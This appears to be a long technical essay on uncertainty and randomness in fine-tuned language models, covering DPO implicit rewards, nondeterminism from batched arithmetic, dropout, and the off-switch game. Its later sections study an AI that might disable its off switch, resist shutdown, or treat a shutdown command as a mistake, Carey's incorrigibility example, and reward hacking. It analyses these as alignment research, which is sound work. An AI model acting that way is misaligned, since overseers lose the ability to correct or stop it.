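In practice the most probable text is often good. Rafailov and colleagues fine-tuned models to summarise Reddit posts and had GPT-4 compare the summaries with ones written by people. The model trained with PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, did best at temperature zero, where GPT-4 preferred its summaries 57% of the time. In a 2024 paper, they searched for more probable summaries by keeping several partial drafts at each step. With five drafts the win rate rose by 10–15%, but with more than five the summaries became much longer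 and won less often.

### What dividing out the reference policy recovers

The formula for the best policy also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

r(a) = β ln[π*(a)/π_ref(a)] + β ln Z

The first term on the right, known as the implicit reward, measures how much fine-tuning has raised or lowered an answer's probability relative to the reference. In the example at β = 1, the implicit rewards are ln(0.768/0.9) = −0.159 and ln(0.232/0.1) = 0.841. They differ by exactly 1, as the true rewards do, but each is lower than the true reward by ln Z.

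Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, relies on that constant cancelling out. It assumes that the chance of a person preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their rewards, through the formula 1/(1 + exp(−difference)). Since ln Z is the same for both answers, the developer can replace the rewards with implicit rewards and train the language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. A reward difference of 1 means that people choose the better answer 73% of the time, yet the best policy at β = 1 produces it only 23% of the time, because the policy also depends on how rare that answer was to begin with.

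Implicit rewards can't show whether all the answers to a prompt are bad, or whether an answer to one prompt is better than an answer to another, because adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a given prompt changes neither people's predicted comparisons nor the best policy. Calculating implicit rewards also requires the reference policy and β. Someone who had only the fine-tuned model in the example, and assumed that the reference policy was uniform, would conclude that the worse answer was better by 1.2. To the extent that training reached the optimum, the calculation gives the reward function that fits people's comparisons, which may differ from the true one.

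An answer can have a negative implicit reward even if people preferred it. Suppose DPO lowers the probability of a preferred answer from 10% to 8% and that of a rejected one from 5% to 1%. The preferred answer's implicit reward is now negative but still well above the rejected answer's, and the training objective depends only on that difference. The lost probability has gone to answers that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues show in their 2024 paper that some fall like this is expected. Averaged over the reference policy's own answers, the implicit reward equals minus β times a KL divergence, so the average is negative whenever the trained policy differs from the reference policy. Developers often train the reference policy on the preferred answers, and in that case the probability of those answers falls on average.

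Individual tokens are harder to interpret because, for the best policy, a token's implicit reward is its own reward plus the change in the expected value of the rest of the answer. A token can therefore score well because it leads to a good continuation. Rafailov and colleagues tested whether these scores are informative by taking a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changing the salary to $250,000 and the job to a management position. The implicit reward changed mainly at the two false details. This result is encouraging, but it is one illustrative example from a small model. *Towards Bridging the Reward-Generation Gap in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2025) cautions that the best token-by-token policy is hard to reach in practice because people label only whole answers.

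### A posterior over answers

Korbak and colleagues point out that the formula for π* has the form of Bayes' rule, the rule for updating probabilities on evidence. The reference policy is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the best policy is the posterior. At β = 1, the prior odds in the example are 9 to 1 for the first answer, and the evidence favours the second by 2.72 to 1. The posterior odds are 3.31 to 1 for the first answer, which is the same 77% probability as before.

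This posterior is over which answer to give, and the reward is an input to it. Suppose, in an example based on their appendix, that a model writes one text 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, and that 30% of readers find the first inoffensive and 90% the second. The reward for each text is the logarithm of its share of readers, and β = 1. Multiplying each text's probability by its share gives 0.27 and 0.09, so the posterior is 75% for the first text and 25% for the second. These are the chances that each text was the one written, given that a randomly chosen reader found it inoffensive. The calculation treats the shares as known, so the 75% does not express any doubt about them.

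Doubt about the reward can even make the policy less random. Suppose the developer doesn't know which of the two answers in the earlier example is better, and considers rewards of 0 and 1 as likely as 1 and 0. Each answer then has an expected reward of 0.5, so maximising expected reward with the KL penalty leaves the reference policy unchanged, at 90% and 10%, whatever β is. This policy is less random than the even split that was best when the developer knew the rewards exactly and set β to 0.455.

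Korbak and colleagues want a language model to keep its probability spread over many texts for a different reason. Without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on the texts that tie for it. They argue that this would be bad even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly, because a language model should be able to produce varied text. They also cite work on translation, summarisation and code generation in which maximising reward alone made the output less fluent and less diverse.

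They add that a model's full distribution can be used to measure its uncertainty, and that larger models' estimates are often well calibrated. But this is uncertainty about which answer is right, and after fine-tuning the distribution also reflects the reward and β. The formula does not represent uncertainty about the reward itself. The reward model may well be wrong, but it contributes only a score, with no indication of how reliable that score is.

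### Whether the network represents its reward

A table containing only the probabilities 0.77 and 0.23 is enough to carry out the best policy from the worked example. The table contains no rewards, but anyone who knows the reference policy and β can use it to calculate that the rewards differ by 1. Recovering a reward function from a policy therefore does not prove that the policy contains one.

Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, makes a broader argument of this kind about trained networks. In policy-gradient training, reward only determines how the network's parameters change after an action. Suppose a developer rewards a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The updates strengthen whatever processing led the robot to do so, such as recognising litter and reaching for it. Turner thinks the robot will probably end up pursuing tidiness, or something else that accompanied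 reward in training, rather than reward itself. His test is whether an agent would reliably choose reward without the task over the task without reward, and he expects most would not.

Turner argues that selecting policies for high reward need not produce policies that aim at reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. If the target in training is the only red object, a policy that heads for red objects does as well as one that heads for the target. He compares this with evolution, which selected for passing on genes and produced people who mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee an optimal policy for the reward function, but he argues that they require far more exploration than a real agent would do.

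Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments. He agreed that learned policies are probably not purely optimising anything, but argued that a policy that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will tend to do better than one that just tries to complete the task, so gradient descent should favour it over time. He thought limited exploration would prevent this only if reward matched task completion almost perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that an agent which already wants the task done, and understands how its training works, might deliberately avoid situations where reward and task completion differ. Lukas Finnveden found that less plausible if small mismatches are very common, as when an AI can almost always score slightly better by working out what its human rater will like.

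Chris van Merwijk thought Turner's basic point was already in *Risks from Learned Optimization*, an earlier paper he had co-written, and Richard Ngo thought Turner had stated it far too strongly. In a 2023 note, Turner limited the essay to policy-gradient methods that learn without a model of the world. He also acknowledged in the essay that he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, which is now very common.

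The narrow claim that reward can shape a policy without being represented in it seems secure, because it follows from how the updates work. It is much less clear what highly capable networks will end up pursuing, and both sides of that exchange relied mainly on thought experiments. If a network doesn't represent a reward function, it can be neither certain nor uncertain about one, so the spread of its action probabilities can't reflect uncertainty about reward.

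## Randomness that does not come from the sampler

Identical requests often get different answers even at temperature zero, where a program takes the highest-scoring token at every step rather than drawing one at random. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, summarises a test by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in which 1,000 runs at temperature zero gave 80 different completions.

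Rounding in the arithmetic, changes in the information available to the model, and noise that developers deliberately add to the network can all cause variation that does not come from the sampler.

| Source of variation | Depends on gaps in value or score? | Does a fixed seed remove it? | Carries information about what the model knows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding and batching | Yes, at temperature zero it only flips near-ties | No | Very little |
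| Changed context, tools or environment | Not necessarily | No | Not by itself |
| Noise added to continuous actions | Only if training sets its size | Yes | No |
| Noise added to the weights | Yes | Yes | Only if its size tracks what the agent has learned |
| Dropout left on | Yes, if the agent then acts greedily | Yes | Disputed |

### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so a sum can depend on the order of its terms. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits, and token A's score is the sum of 1.00 and four contributions of 0.004. Starting from 1.00, adding the first contribution gives 1.004, which rounds back to 1.00. The same happens with the other three, so the total stays at 1.00. Adding the four small numbers first gives 0.016, and adding 1.00 to that gives 1.016, which rounds to 1.02. If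 token B has a score of 1.01, it ranks above A with the first order of addition but below A with the second.

If a model sampled between these two tokens at temperature 1, the rounding difference would only lower B's probability from 50.25% to 49.75%, whereas at temperature zero it lowers it from 100% to 0%.

Real systems often use BF16, a 16-bit number format with slightly less precision than this example. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) give the case of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. In BF16, the total is about 1.008 if the two small numbers are added first, and exactly 1 otherwise. In FP32, a 32-bit format, the total is the same either way.

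The order changes because servers process requests from many users in batches. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that the low-level routines on a graphics processor (GPU) split long sums into pieces that can be computed in parallel, and that the best split depends on the size of the batch. The numbers for a user's request can therefore be added in a different order depending on how many other people are using the service. Thinking Machines found that the main cause was the batch size, which varies with the load on the server, and not the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish. The software developer Willison (2025) writes that he, like many others, had blamed the finishing order. The routines normally give the same result every time for the same batch.

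Fixing the random seed doesn't help at temperature zero, because there is no random draw. When sampling is on, the same seed can still produce different choices. In the earlier example with three restaurants, A's stretch of the line ended at 0.665. If rounding moves that boundary to 0.667, the same draw of 0.666 selects A instead of B.

The direct remedy is batch invariance. *CoRun* (2026) defines a routine as batch-invariant if a request receives the same output regardless of what the batch contains and the request's position in it. This usually means always adding numbers in the same order. With such routines, all 1,000 runs in the Thinking Machines test gave the same completion. Batch invariance makes the output repeatable but not more accurate. In the example above, a batch-invariant server might pick B every time, even though A's exact score of 1.016 is higher.

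Estimates of how much deterministic output slows generation vary widely. In a test by Gond and colleagues, a server handling 11 requests produced 931 tokens per second, but about 415 when one request needed deterministic output, because the whole batch had to use the slower routines. Rane (2026), in *Exact on Paper*, measured a slowdown of about 4% with different software and hardware, though other jobs were running on the same GPU and the figure is rough.

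### How often rounding changes an answer

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on five sets of mathematics and coding problems at temperature zero. They repeated each test under 12 settings, which combined two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 and 32. The largest effect was on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that writes long chains of reasoning, had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the settings, or almost three problems. In FP32, the standard deviation was zero. The two models that do not reason at length had standard deviations below 2 points even in BF16.

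The effect on accuracy looks larger on a small test. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, more than 90% of the same reasoning model's BF16 answers diverged at some point, but the standard deviation of its accuracy was only about 1 percentage point. Most changes in the text either did not affect whether an answer was correct or cancelled out.

Yuan and colleagues also report that precision affects tests with sampling switched on, but this evidence is weaker. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, the reasoning model's average accuracy varied by 1.7 points across settings in BF16 and 1.2 in FP32. If each of the 480 attempts at the 30 problems were a fair coin toss, the average would have a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so ordinary sampling could explain most of the variation. With 64 attempts per problem, accuracy varied more in FP32 than in BF16.

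Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities instead of text. They ran four models on four kinds of processor and repeated every configuration 50 times, each time placing a test question in a batch with other randomly chosen questions. They compared runs only up to the point where the texts first differed. The probabilities varied most across runs when they were between about 0.2 and 0.8, and hardly at all near 0 or 1.

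The logits varied by similar amounts everywhere, so the softmax explains this pattern. A small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by about p(1 − p) times as much. If the logit rises by 0.1, a probability of 0.5 rises by 2.5 percentage points, while a probability of 0.99 rises by only 0.1. The large shifts therefore show where the network's probabilities were already spread out, which anyone can see given the probabilities from a single run.

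At temperature zero, the change in probability matters only if it alters which token ranks first. Chu, Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *MarginGate*, found that batching changed the top token at 0.3% to 1.3% of steps across five models, counting only steps before the texts diverged. In four of the models, the replacement token was always among the original top three. One such flip usually changes the rest of the answer. When Gond and colleagues compared requests run alone with the same requests run in batches, the first few hundred tokens typically matched, but after the first difference the texts seldom agreed again for more than a token or two.

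Rane measured how often these flips change whether an answer is correct. A 4-billion-parameter model answered 3,380 questions at temperature zero, and reordering the same requests changed 29% of the texts but only 1.72% of the grades. Overall accuracy barely changed, because about as many answers became right as became wrong. Reordering changed nothing when the model ran with batch-invariant routines.

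In the same experiment, answers were most likely to flip on questions where the model's top two tokens often had similar probabilities. Answer length predicted flips almost as well, since a longer answer gives rounding more chances to change a token. Counting flips is therefore a poor way to measure a model's uncertainty. A near-tie between tokens may also be unrelated to uncertainty about the answer. In one divergence that Yuan and colleagues show, the competing tokens were "know" and "have", with probabilities of 49.75% and 43.91% in one run and 46.64% and 46.65% in the other.

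Researchers disagree about how batch size matters. Fu and colleagues found larger variation in bigger batches, while Yuan and colleagues found it in smaller ones. In *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026) found that the typical disturbance changed by only 3% between batches of 2 and 64, but disappeared at certain text lengths. With texts of 384 tokens, one model's scores shifted at more than half of the steps in batches of 8 or 16, and at none in batches of 32. The routine that the software uses for each input shape probably matters more than batch size itself.

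### Training a network to avoid near-ties

Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty also tried to make flips rarer by changing the network. They first measured where flips occur, using a small model and 32,640 steps. All 62 flips happened where the top two logits were less than 0.05 apart, a group that contained only 4.3% of the steps. They then fine-tuned a model with an extra penalty,

max(0, m − (z₁ − z₂))

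where z₁ and z₂ are the two highest logits and m is the gap they wanted. The penalty is zero once the gap reaches m. They set m at twice the size of a nearly worst-case rounding disturbance, since rounding might lower the first logit and raise the second.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, ordinary fine-tuning left 197 flips and fine-tuning with the penalty left 128, or 35% fewer. The share of answers that differed between a batch of 1 and a batch of 32 fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell, from 35.9% to 33.1%. The remaining flips occurred at gaps as large as before, because training does not alter the rounding and the penalty only discourages small gaps. The penalty gave no benefit on programming problems, and all the trained models were small, with at most about half a billion parameters.

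The penalty widens the gap between the top two tokens whether or not the first is correct. The fine-tuned model was more consistent but slightly less accurate.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue that deterministic output should not be the default, because a single answer per question hides rare failures and alternative lines of reasoning. They want the frequencies of different answers to stay stable across runs and hardware instead. This is a good argument against judging a model by one greedy answer, but not against batch invariance, since a server can remove the rounding differences and still sample many answers.

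### Changed context, tools and environment

Two runs may also differ because the model received different input. Someone who types the same request twice sees only part of what the model reads. Hydari and Iqbal list other parts that can change, including retrieved documents, stored memories, the available tools and the operator's instructions. In an agent, the results of actions also vary, since a database may have a new entry, a website may have changed, or a tool may fail to respond in time.

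Suppose a customer-support agent looks up an order. In one run, the database shows that the parcel arrived, and the agent refuses a refund. In the next, the lookup times out, and the agent passes the case to a person. A deterministic policy that is certain of its values could behave this way, just as the diner can follow the rule "A when alone, B with friends". The difference in value between the two actions may be large in both runs.

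A fixed seed does not control what a database or website returns, so two runs with the same seed can still differ. Developers who have recorded the full context and tool results can replay them with sampling and rounding controlled. If each run's inputs then produce the same actions as before, the original difference between the runs came from the inputs. Such a difference shows that the policy responds to something in its situation, but it does not measure how sure the model is. For example, the second run may have differed because the model retrieved a useful document that gave it more information.

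Some differences between servers come from both rounding and settings. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, cites a study in which one model's accuracy on GSM8K varied by 16.6 percentage points across five serving programs. Part of the variation was numerical, and part came from default settings that the operators could have corrected. In one of Verma's own tests, changing a single setting, the limit on answer length, from 8 tokens to 1,024 raised accuracy from 0.08% to 93.18%.

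### Noise added to actions and weights

In reinforcement learning, developers often add noise so that the agent tries different actions. When an action is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, the network typically outputs one number, say 10 degrees, and the program adds normally distributed noise to it, which is repeatable if the random seed is fixed. If the developer sets the standard deviation to 2 degrees, the noise has the same spread on an open road as on a narrow bridge. Unlike softmax sampling, this method does not adjust for how bad a mistake would be.

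The network can also learn the standard deviation, σ. Suppose the agent knows the best angle exactly, and an error of x degrees costs it kx² in reward. The average cost of the noise is then kσ². With an entropy bonus at temperature T, the agent maximises

−kσ² + T ln σ

because the entropy of a normal distribution is ln σ plus a constant. The maximum is at σ = √(T/2k). If T is 0.1 and k is 0.0125, σ is 2 degrees, and if errors cost four times as much, it is 1 degree. The learned spread therefore depends on the bonus and on how costly errors are, while the agent has no doubt at all about the best angle.

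Developers can instead add noise to the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. They often draw the noise once and keep it for a whole run, so the agent behaves consistently during a run but changes between runs. This closely resembles the hypothesis sampler, and noise of the right size would make the agent choose A as often as that sampler does.

But the hypothesis sampler's spread came from a posterior, whereas the developer or the training method sets the size of weight noise. The noise reflects what the agent has learned only if the method makes it do so. Some methods instead adjust the noise to keep the change in the agent's actions at a chosen level, so an experienced agent and a beginner may vary their actions equally.

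### Dropout as approximate uncertainty

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from depending too heavily on any one unit. Developers normally turn it off after training. If they leave it on, every pass through the network uses a different selection of units, and the same input can produce different outputs. A fixed random seed would make the selections repeatable without changing what the network has learned.

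Gal and Ghahramani (2016), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that the spread of a network's outputs across repeated runs with dropout approximates epistemic uncertainty. They treated each random selection of units as a draw of the network's weights, and showed that training with dropout and a standard penalty on large weights approximately fits a distribution over weights to the posterior. On this reading, each run samples a hypothesis that the data still allow, and an agent that runs the network once and takes the best action under that sample would be a hypothesis sampler. In a small navigation task, such an agent learned faster than an epsilon-greedy one.

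Osband (2016), in *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, objected that with a fixed dropout rate the spread need not shrink as data accumulate. Suppose a network with a single unit and a dropout rate of 50% learns to predict the chance of a good meal at restaurant B. When the unit is off, the output is always 0, and training cannot change that. When the unit is on, the prediction that best fits six good meals and two bad ones is 0.75. Half of the passes therefore give 0 and half give 0.75, a standard deviation of 0.375. After 600 good meals and 200 bad ones, the outputs are the same, although the true posterior's standard deviation has fallen from 0.14 to 0.015.

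The spread also depends on the size of the network. If 100 identical units share the prediction, the standard deviation falls from 0.375 to 0.074, although the larger network was trained on the same meals.

One reply is that the dropout rate should not stay fixed. *Concrete Dropout* (Gal, Hron and Kendall, 2017) has the network learn the rate along with its weights. The training objective balances fitting the data against staying close to the prior, and the data count for more as they accumulate, so the rate can fall. To match the posterior's standard deviation in the one-unit example, the rate would have to fall from about 3.5% after eight meals to about 0.04% after 800. Learning the rate answers the objection in principle, but how well it works depends on how close the learned rate gets to the right value. Even the right standard deviation would not reproduce the posterior here, because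 the tiny network can output only 0 or one other number.

Defenders can also point out that the spread is often useful for comparing inputs, even when its absolute size is wrong. Gal and Ghahramani found that it grew as inputs moved further from their network's training data. That may be enough for a system that flags unfamiliar cases for a person to check, but it does not help an agent that chooses between the same two restaurants every week. If the spread never shrinks, the agent will still sometimes choose the worse one, however much it learns.

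Osband's objection seems right about dropout at a fixed rate, which is how developers most often use it. The spread may still contain some information about what the network has yet to learn, but it also depends on the dropout rate and the network's size. Developers can check by training the same network on more data of the same kind. If the spread on familiar inputs stays the same, it isn't measuring epistemic uncertainty on those inputs.

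## Uncertainty about the reward function and what it makes an agent do

Being uncertain about the reward doesn't give an agent that maximises expected reward a reason to choose at random among the actions that could turn out best, even if it has a sound measure of that uncertainty. The agent may instead hedge, ask a question or let someone else decide.

### Averaging over reward functions

A posterior over reward functions gives a probability to each reward function r that the agent still considers possible after seeing evidence D. Bayes' rule supplies it:

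P(r | D) = P(D | r) P(r) / P(D)

Suppose the diner has to choose a restaurant for a guest who prefers either quiet places or lively ones, and the diner initially considers both equally likely. The diner then learns that the guest once picked a quiet café over a busy bar. If a guest who prefers quiet places would do that 60% of the time and one who prefers lively places 40% of the time, the posterior is 0.6 for quiet and 0.4 for lively. Restaurant A is quiet, B is lively, and C has a quiet room next to a busy bar.

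| Restaurant | Reward if the guest likes quiet (0.6) | Reward if the guest likes noise (0.4) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| C | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The expected reward of a policy π averages over both the reward functions and the policy's own random choices. Swapping the order of the two sums gives

J(π) = Σᵣ P(r | D) Σₐ π(a) r(a) = Σₐ π(a) r̄(a)

where r̄(a) is the average reward of action a across the hypotheses. J is therefore a weighted average of the numbers r̄(a), with the policy's probabilities as the weights. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, and the agent gets the largest term by always taking the action with the highest r̄. Randomising costs nothing if two actions tie, but it never helps.

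The same argument covers longer tasks. A policy's total reward is the sum, over every situation and action, of how often the policy takes that action in that situation multiplied by the reward for doing so. This sum is also linear in the reward function, so the agent can again replace the posterior with r̄. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this result as well known and adds that it assumes the agent can't learn more about its reward. The result also assumes that the agent maximises expected reward, and some other objectives call for randomness.

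Uncertainty still affects which action the agent takes. The diner books C every time, although C isn't the best choice under either hypothesis. A hypothesis sampler would book A 60% of the time and B 40% of the time. Its average reward would be 0.52, compared with 0.7 for always booking C.

### What it is worth to find out

If the diner could ask the guest and get a reliable answer, the reward would be 1 in either case. The answer is therefore worth 0.3, the difference between 1 and the 0.7 from booking C. The general formula for the value of perfect information is

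E[maxₐ r(a)] − maxₐ E[r(a)]

It is never negative, because an agent that learns the answer can always ignore it.

A less reliable answer is worth less. If a mutual friend's guess is right 80% of the time, the diner follows it and averages 0.8, a gain of 0.1. If the friend is right only 60% of the time, the guess is worth nothing because it can't change the booking. Even when the friend guesses "quiet", the probability that the guest likes quiet rises only to 0.69, so C, at 0.7, is still the better booking.

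### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the value of information to a robot that a person might want to turn off. The robot can act at once, which is worth U to the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the person, but it is uncertain about U.

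A person who knows U and chooses well will allow the action when U is positive and block it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the average of max(U, 0). That is at least as much as acting or stopping is worth, and more than either if the robot thinks U could be positive or negative.

Suppose the robot's belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ = 0.5 and standard deviation σ = 1. Acting is worth 0.5. Waiting is worth

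μΦ(μ/σ) + σφ(μ/σ) = 0.5 × 0.691 + 1 × 0.352 = 0.698

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at a point and Φ is the area to the left of that point. The person blocks the action about 31% of the time, and the losses avoided add 0.198 to the average. With the mean held at 0.5, the gain depends on how unsure the robot is:

| Standard deviation of belief | Worth of acting | Worth of waiting | Gain from waiting |
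|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.542 | 0.042 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.698 | 0.198 |
| 2 | 0.500 | 1.073 | 0.573 |

The robot's policy here is deterministic, since it always waits. Waiting helps only if the person's decision depends on U. If lightning switched the robot off 31% of the time regardless of U, waiting would be worth 0.69 × 0.5, or about 0.35, which is less than the 0.5 expected from acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the robot has to treat the person's choice as evidence about what the person wants.

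### A certain agent that also gains by deferring

An agent with no reward uncertainty can gain almost as much from waiting for a person's decision as the uncertain agent does. Suppose it is sure that acting is worth 0.5 and stopping is worth 0, but chooses between them by softmax at temperature 1. It acts 62% of the time, so it earns 0.311 on average. A person who knows the value will always let it act, so waiting is worth 0.5. The agent therefore gains 0.189 by waiting, compared with 0.198 for the uncertain agent.

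The certain agent needs the person only to override its sampling, so automatic approval of every proposal would help it just as much, though it would not help the uncertain agent. Lowering the temperature to 0.1 cuts the certain agent's gain to 0.003. The uncertain agent's gain stays at 0.198 because it already acts deterministically. An agent that samples at temperature 1 using the average value of 0.5 has both problems and gains 0.387 by waiting, the sum of the two effects.

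How often an agent waits would be poor evidence of whether it is uncertain about the reward function. If both agents chose between acting, waiting and stopping by softmax at temperature 1, the uncertain agent would wait 43% of the time and the certain one 38%.

Training can also produce deference without building in uncertainty about what the person wants. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), which contains the off-switch game as a special case, an AI chooses whether to act alone or ask, and a person chooses whether to oversee it. The AI's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned.

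### Objections to relying on deference

People make mistakes, and an agent that expects mistakes has less reason to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. They model errors with a softmax, so that the person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/τ)), where τ is the person's temperature. For the robot with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, the results are:

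| Person's temperature τ | Worth of waiting | Better option |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no errors) | 0.698 | Wait |
| 0.5 | 0.605 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.500 | Neither |
| 2 | 0.396 | Act at once |

With normal beliefs and a positive mean, the break-even temperature is σ²/(2μ). At that temperature, the expected loss from good actions the person wrongly blocks equals the expected harm avoided by blocking bad ones. As σ shrinks, the robot tolerates less error, and a robot that is sure of U will wait only for a person who never errs. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) argues that normal beliefs and softmax errors are usually unrealistic. It works out the robot's choice for any belief and any pattern of errors, and finds that the choice depends on only five statistics.

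Waiting may also take time or attention. A check that lowers the reward by 0.05 is worthwhile when the standard deviation is 1 but not when it is 0.5, because the gain from checking is then only 0.042.

A deeper objection is that the robot loses its reason to defer as it learns U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that in their game the person's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn U some other way, it might disable the switch, learn U, and then decide. Perfect learning would also give it 0.698, which is more than it would get by waiting for a person who makes errors or whose check reduces the payoff. Once it has learned U, the standard deviation of its belief is zero, so it gains nothing by deferring. Even before then, while still unsure, it may resist being switched off because it expects to make good decisions later.

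This is the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) attributes it to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, which raised it in response to the approach favoured by Stuart Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. Defenders of that approach can reply that an agent which has correctly learned what people want does no harm by ceasing to defer to them, because it now knows better than they do by their own standards.

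The reply works only if the true reward function was among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the guest mainly needs a restaurant without stairs, a possibility the diner never considered. After enough dinners, the diner may become certain that the guest likes quiet places and dismiss a complaint about A as a slip. More evidence has removed the uncertainty without correcting the error. The dispute therefore seems to depend on whether anyone can write down both a set of hypotheses that includes the true reward function and a sound way to identify it. Reward uncertainty doesn't solve that problem, though it may make an agent safer while it is still learning.

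Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives a numerical example of this kind of failure. An AI can take a safe path worth 1 or a risky path worth either 2 or −50, depending on an unknown feature of the person's reward. The AI correctly considers the two cases equally likely. But there is a 10% chance that its programmers made a sign error that leads it to value the bad outcome at +54. The AI is then still uncertain which case holds, but it rates the risky path above the safe one in both, at 2 or 54 against 1, so no instruction can change its decision, including an instruction to shut down. The error and the bad case coincide 5% of the time, which contributes −2.5 to the average. Since no other outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative whatever the person does.

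*The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that behaviour alone can't reveal both what a person wants and how rationally they pursue it. Someone therefore has to build in an assumption about how strongly a shutdown command reflects the person's wishes. If that assumption is wrong, the agent may treat a command as a mistake.

The agent may also know things that the person does not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI helps someone delete files. The person knows whether their computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI can see whether the code it has received is the old or new kind. All four combinations of version and code are equally likely.

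| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always waits, the person does best by blocking the code on version 1.0 and allowing it on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and waits only when the code is new, the average rises to 7/4. This is true even though the AI is unsure whether the old code will work and the person makes no errors.

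Garber and colleagues prove that an AI never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows, and can always defer if the person knows everything it knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can make the best policy defer less. Their model assumes that asking carries no penalty and that the person is rational.

### Measuring reward uncertainty in fine-tuning

A reward model's single score can hide a lot of uncertainty, as Banerjee and Gopalan showed in *Towards Reliable Alignment* (2024). They trained ten reward models on the same data with the same settings, and the models gave widely different scores to the same answer about who created Superman. The differences come from randomness in training, such as the order of the examples. Reward models are sensitive to this randomness because developers train them on relatively little data, usually for only one or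 two passes.

A developer can use this disagreement by training an ensemble of several reward models, taking the average of their scores as the reward and the spread as a measure of uncertainty. Banerjee and Gopalan trained ten models on about 50,000 comparisons. However, a small ensemble measures the spread poorly. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) calculates that with five models and normally distributed scores, the estimated variance is typically off by about 71%. The models can also agree on a wrong score because they learned from the same data.

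The alternative is a distributional reward model, a single network that outputs a range of possible rewards for each answer. In *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), the network outputs a mean and a standard deviation. The model predicts the chance that a person prefers one answer to another by averaging over the possible rewards for both, and ordinary comparisons are enough to train it.

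Sun and colleagues measure uncertainty by how much an answer's reward distribution overlaps with those of other answers. They don't use the standard deviation directly because a deviation of 10 matters little if other answers score 10,000 points higher or lower. In their tests, the overlap measure was 48% to 110% higher on mathematics, legal questions and foreign-language text than on ordinary chat, which the model had trained on. It also rose as they reversed preference labels in the training data, until half were reversed.

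The uncertainty about unfamiliar text is epistemic, so the developer can reduce it by collecting more comparisons, but real disagreement between people would remain. A penalty based on the combined measure will discourage both unfamiliar and disputed answers.

### Turning uncertainty into pessimism

Fine-tuning pushes a language model towards answers that a reward model scores highly, and some of those scores are high only because the reward model is wrong. Researchers call it reward hacking when scores keep rising while the answers get worse. Pessimism is meant to prevent this by lowering an answer's reward when the reward is uncertain.

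*A Unifying Lens* derives a specific penalty. It imagines an adversary who replaces the believed distribution of rewards p with a less favourable one, Q, but has to pay β times the KL divergence between them. The adversary chooses Q to minimise

E_Q[r] + β × D(Q‖p)

and the minimum is the effective reward:

r̃ = −β ln E_p[exp(−r/β)]

For a normal belief with mean μ and variance σ², the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)). Taking the logarithm and multiplying by −β gives

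r̃ = μ − σ²/(2β)

The result follows from the adversary's best move, which is to shift the bell curve down by σ²/β. This shift incurs a divergence penalty of σ²/(2β), so the net reduction is σ²/(2β). The paper uses the same β here as in the penalty for departing from the reference policy, but notes that the two could differ.

Suppose one answer has a mean reward of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while another has a mean of 1.2 and a standard deviation of 1.0. The reference policy gives them equal probability.

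| β | Effective reward, first answer | Effective reward, second answer | Share of second answer using means | Share of second answer using effective rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.999 | 1.100 | 51.0% | 50.5% |
| 1 | 0.995 | 0.700 | 55.0% | 42.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.990 | 0.200 | 59.9% | 17.1% |

The order changes at β ≈ 2.5. In each column of shares, uncertainty affects the policy only through the scores, and β sets how strongly the policy responds to them.

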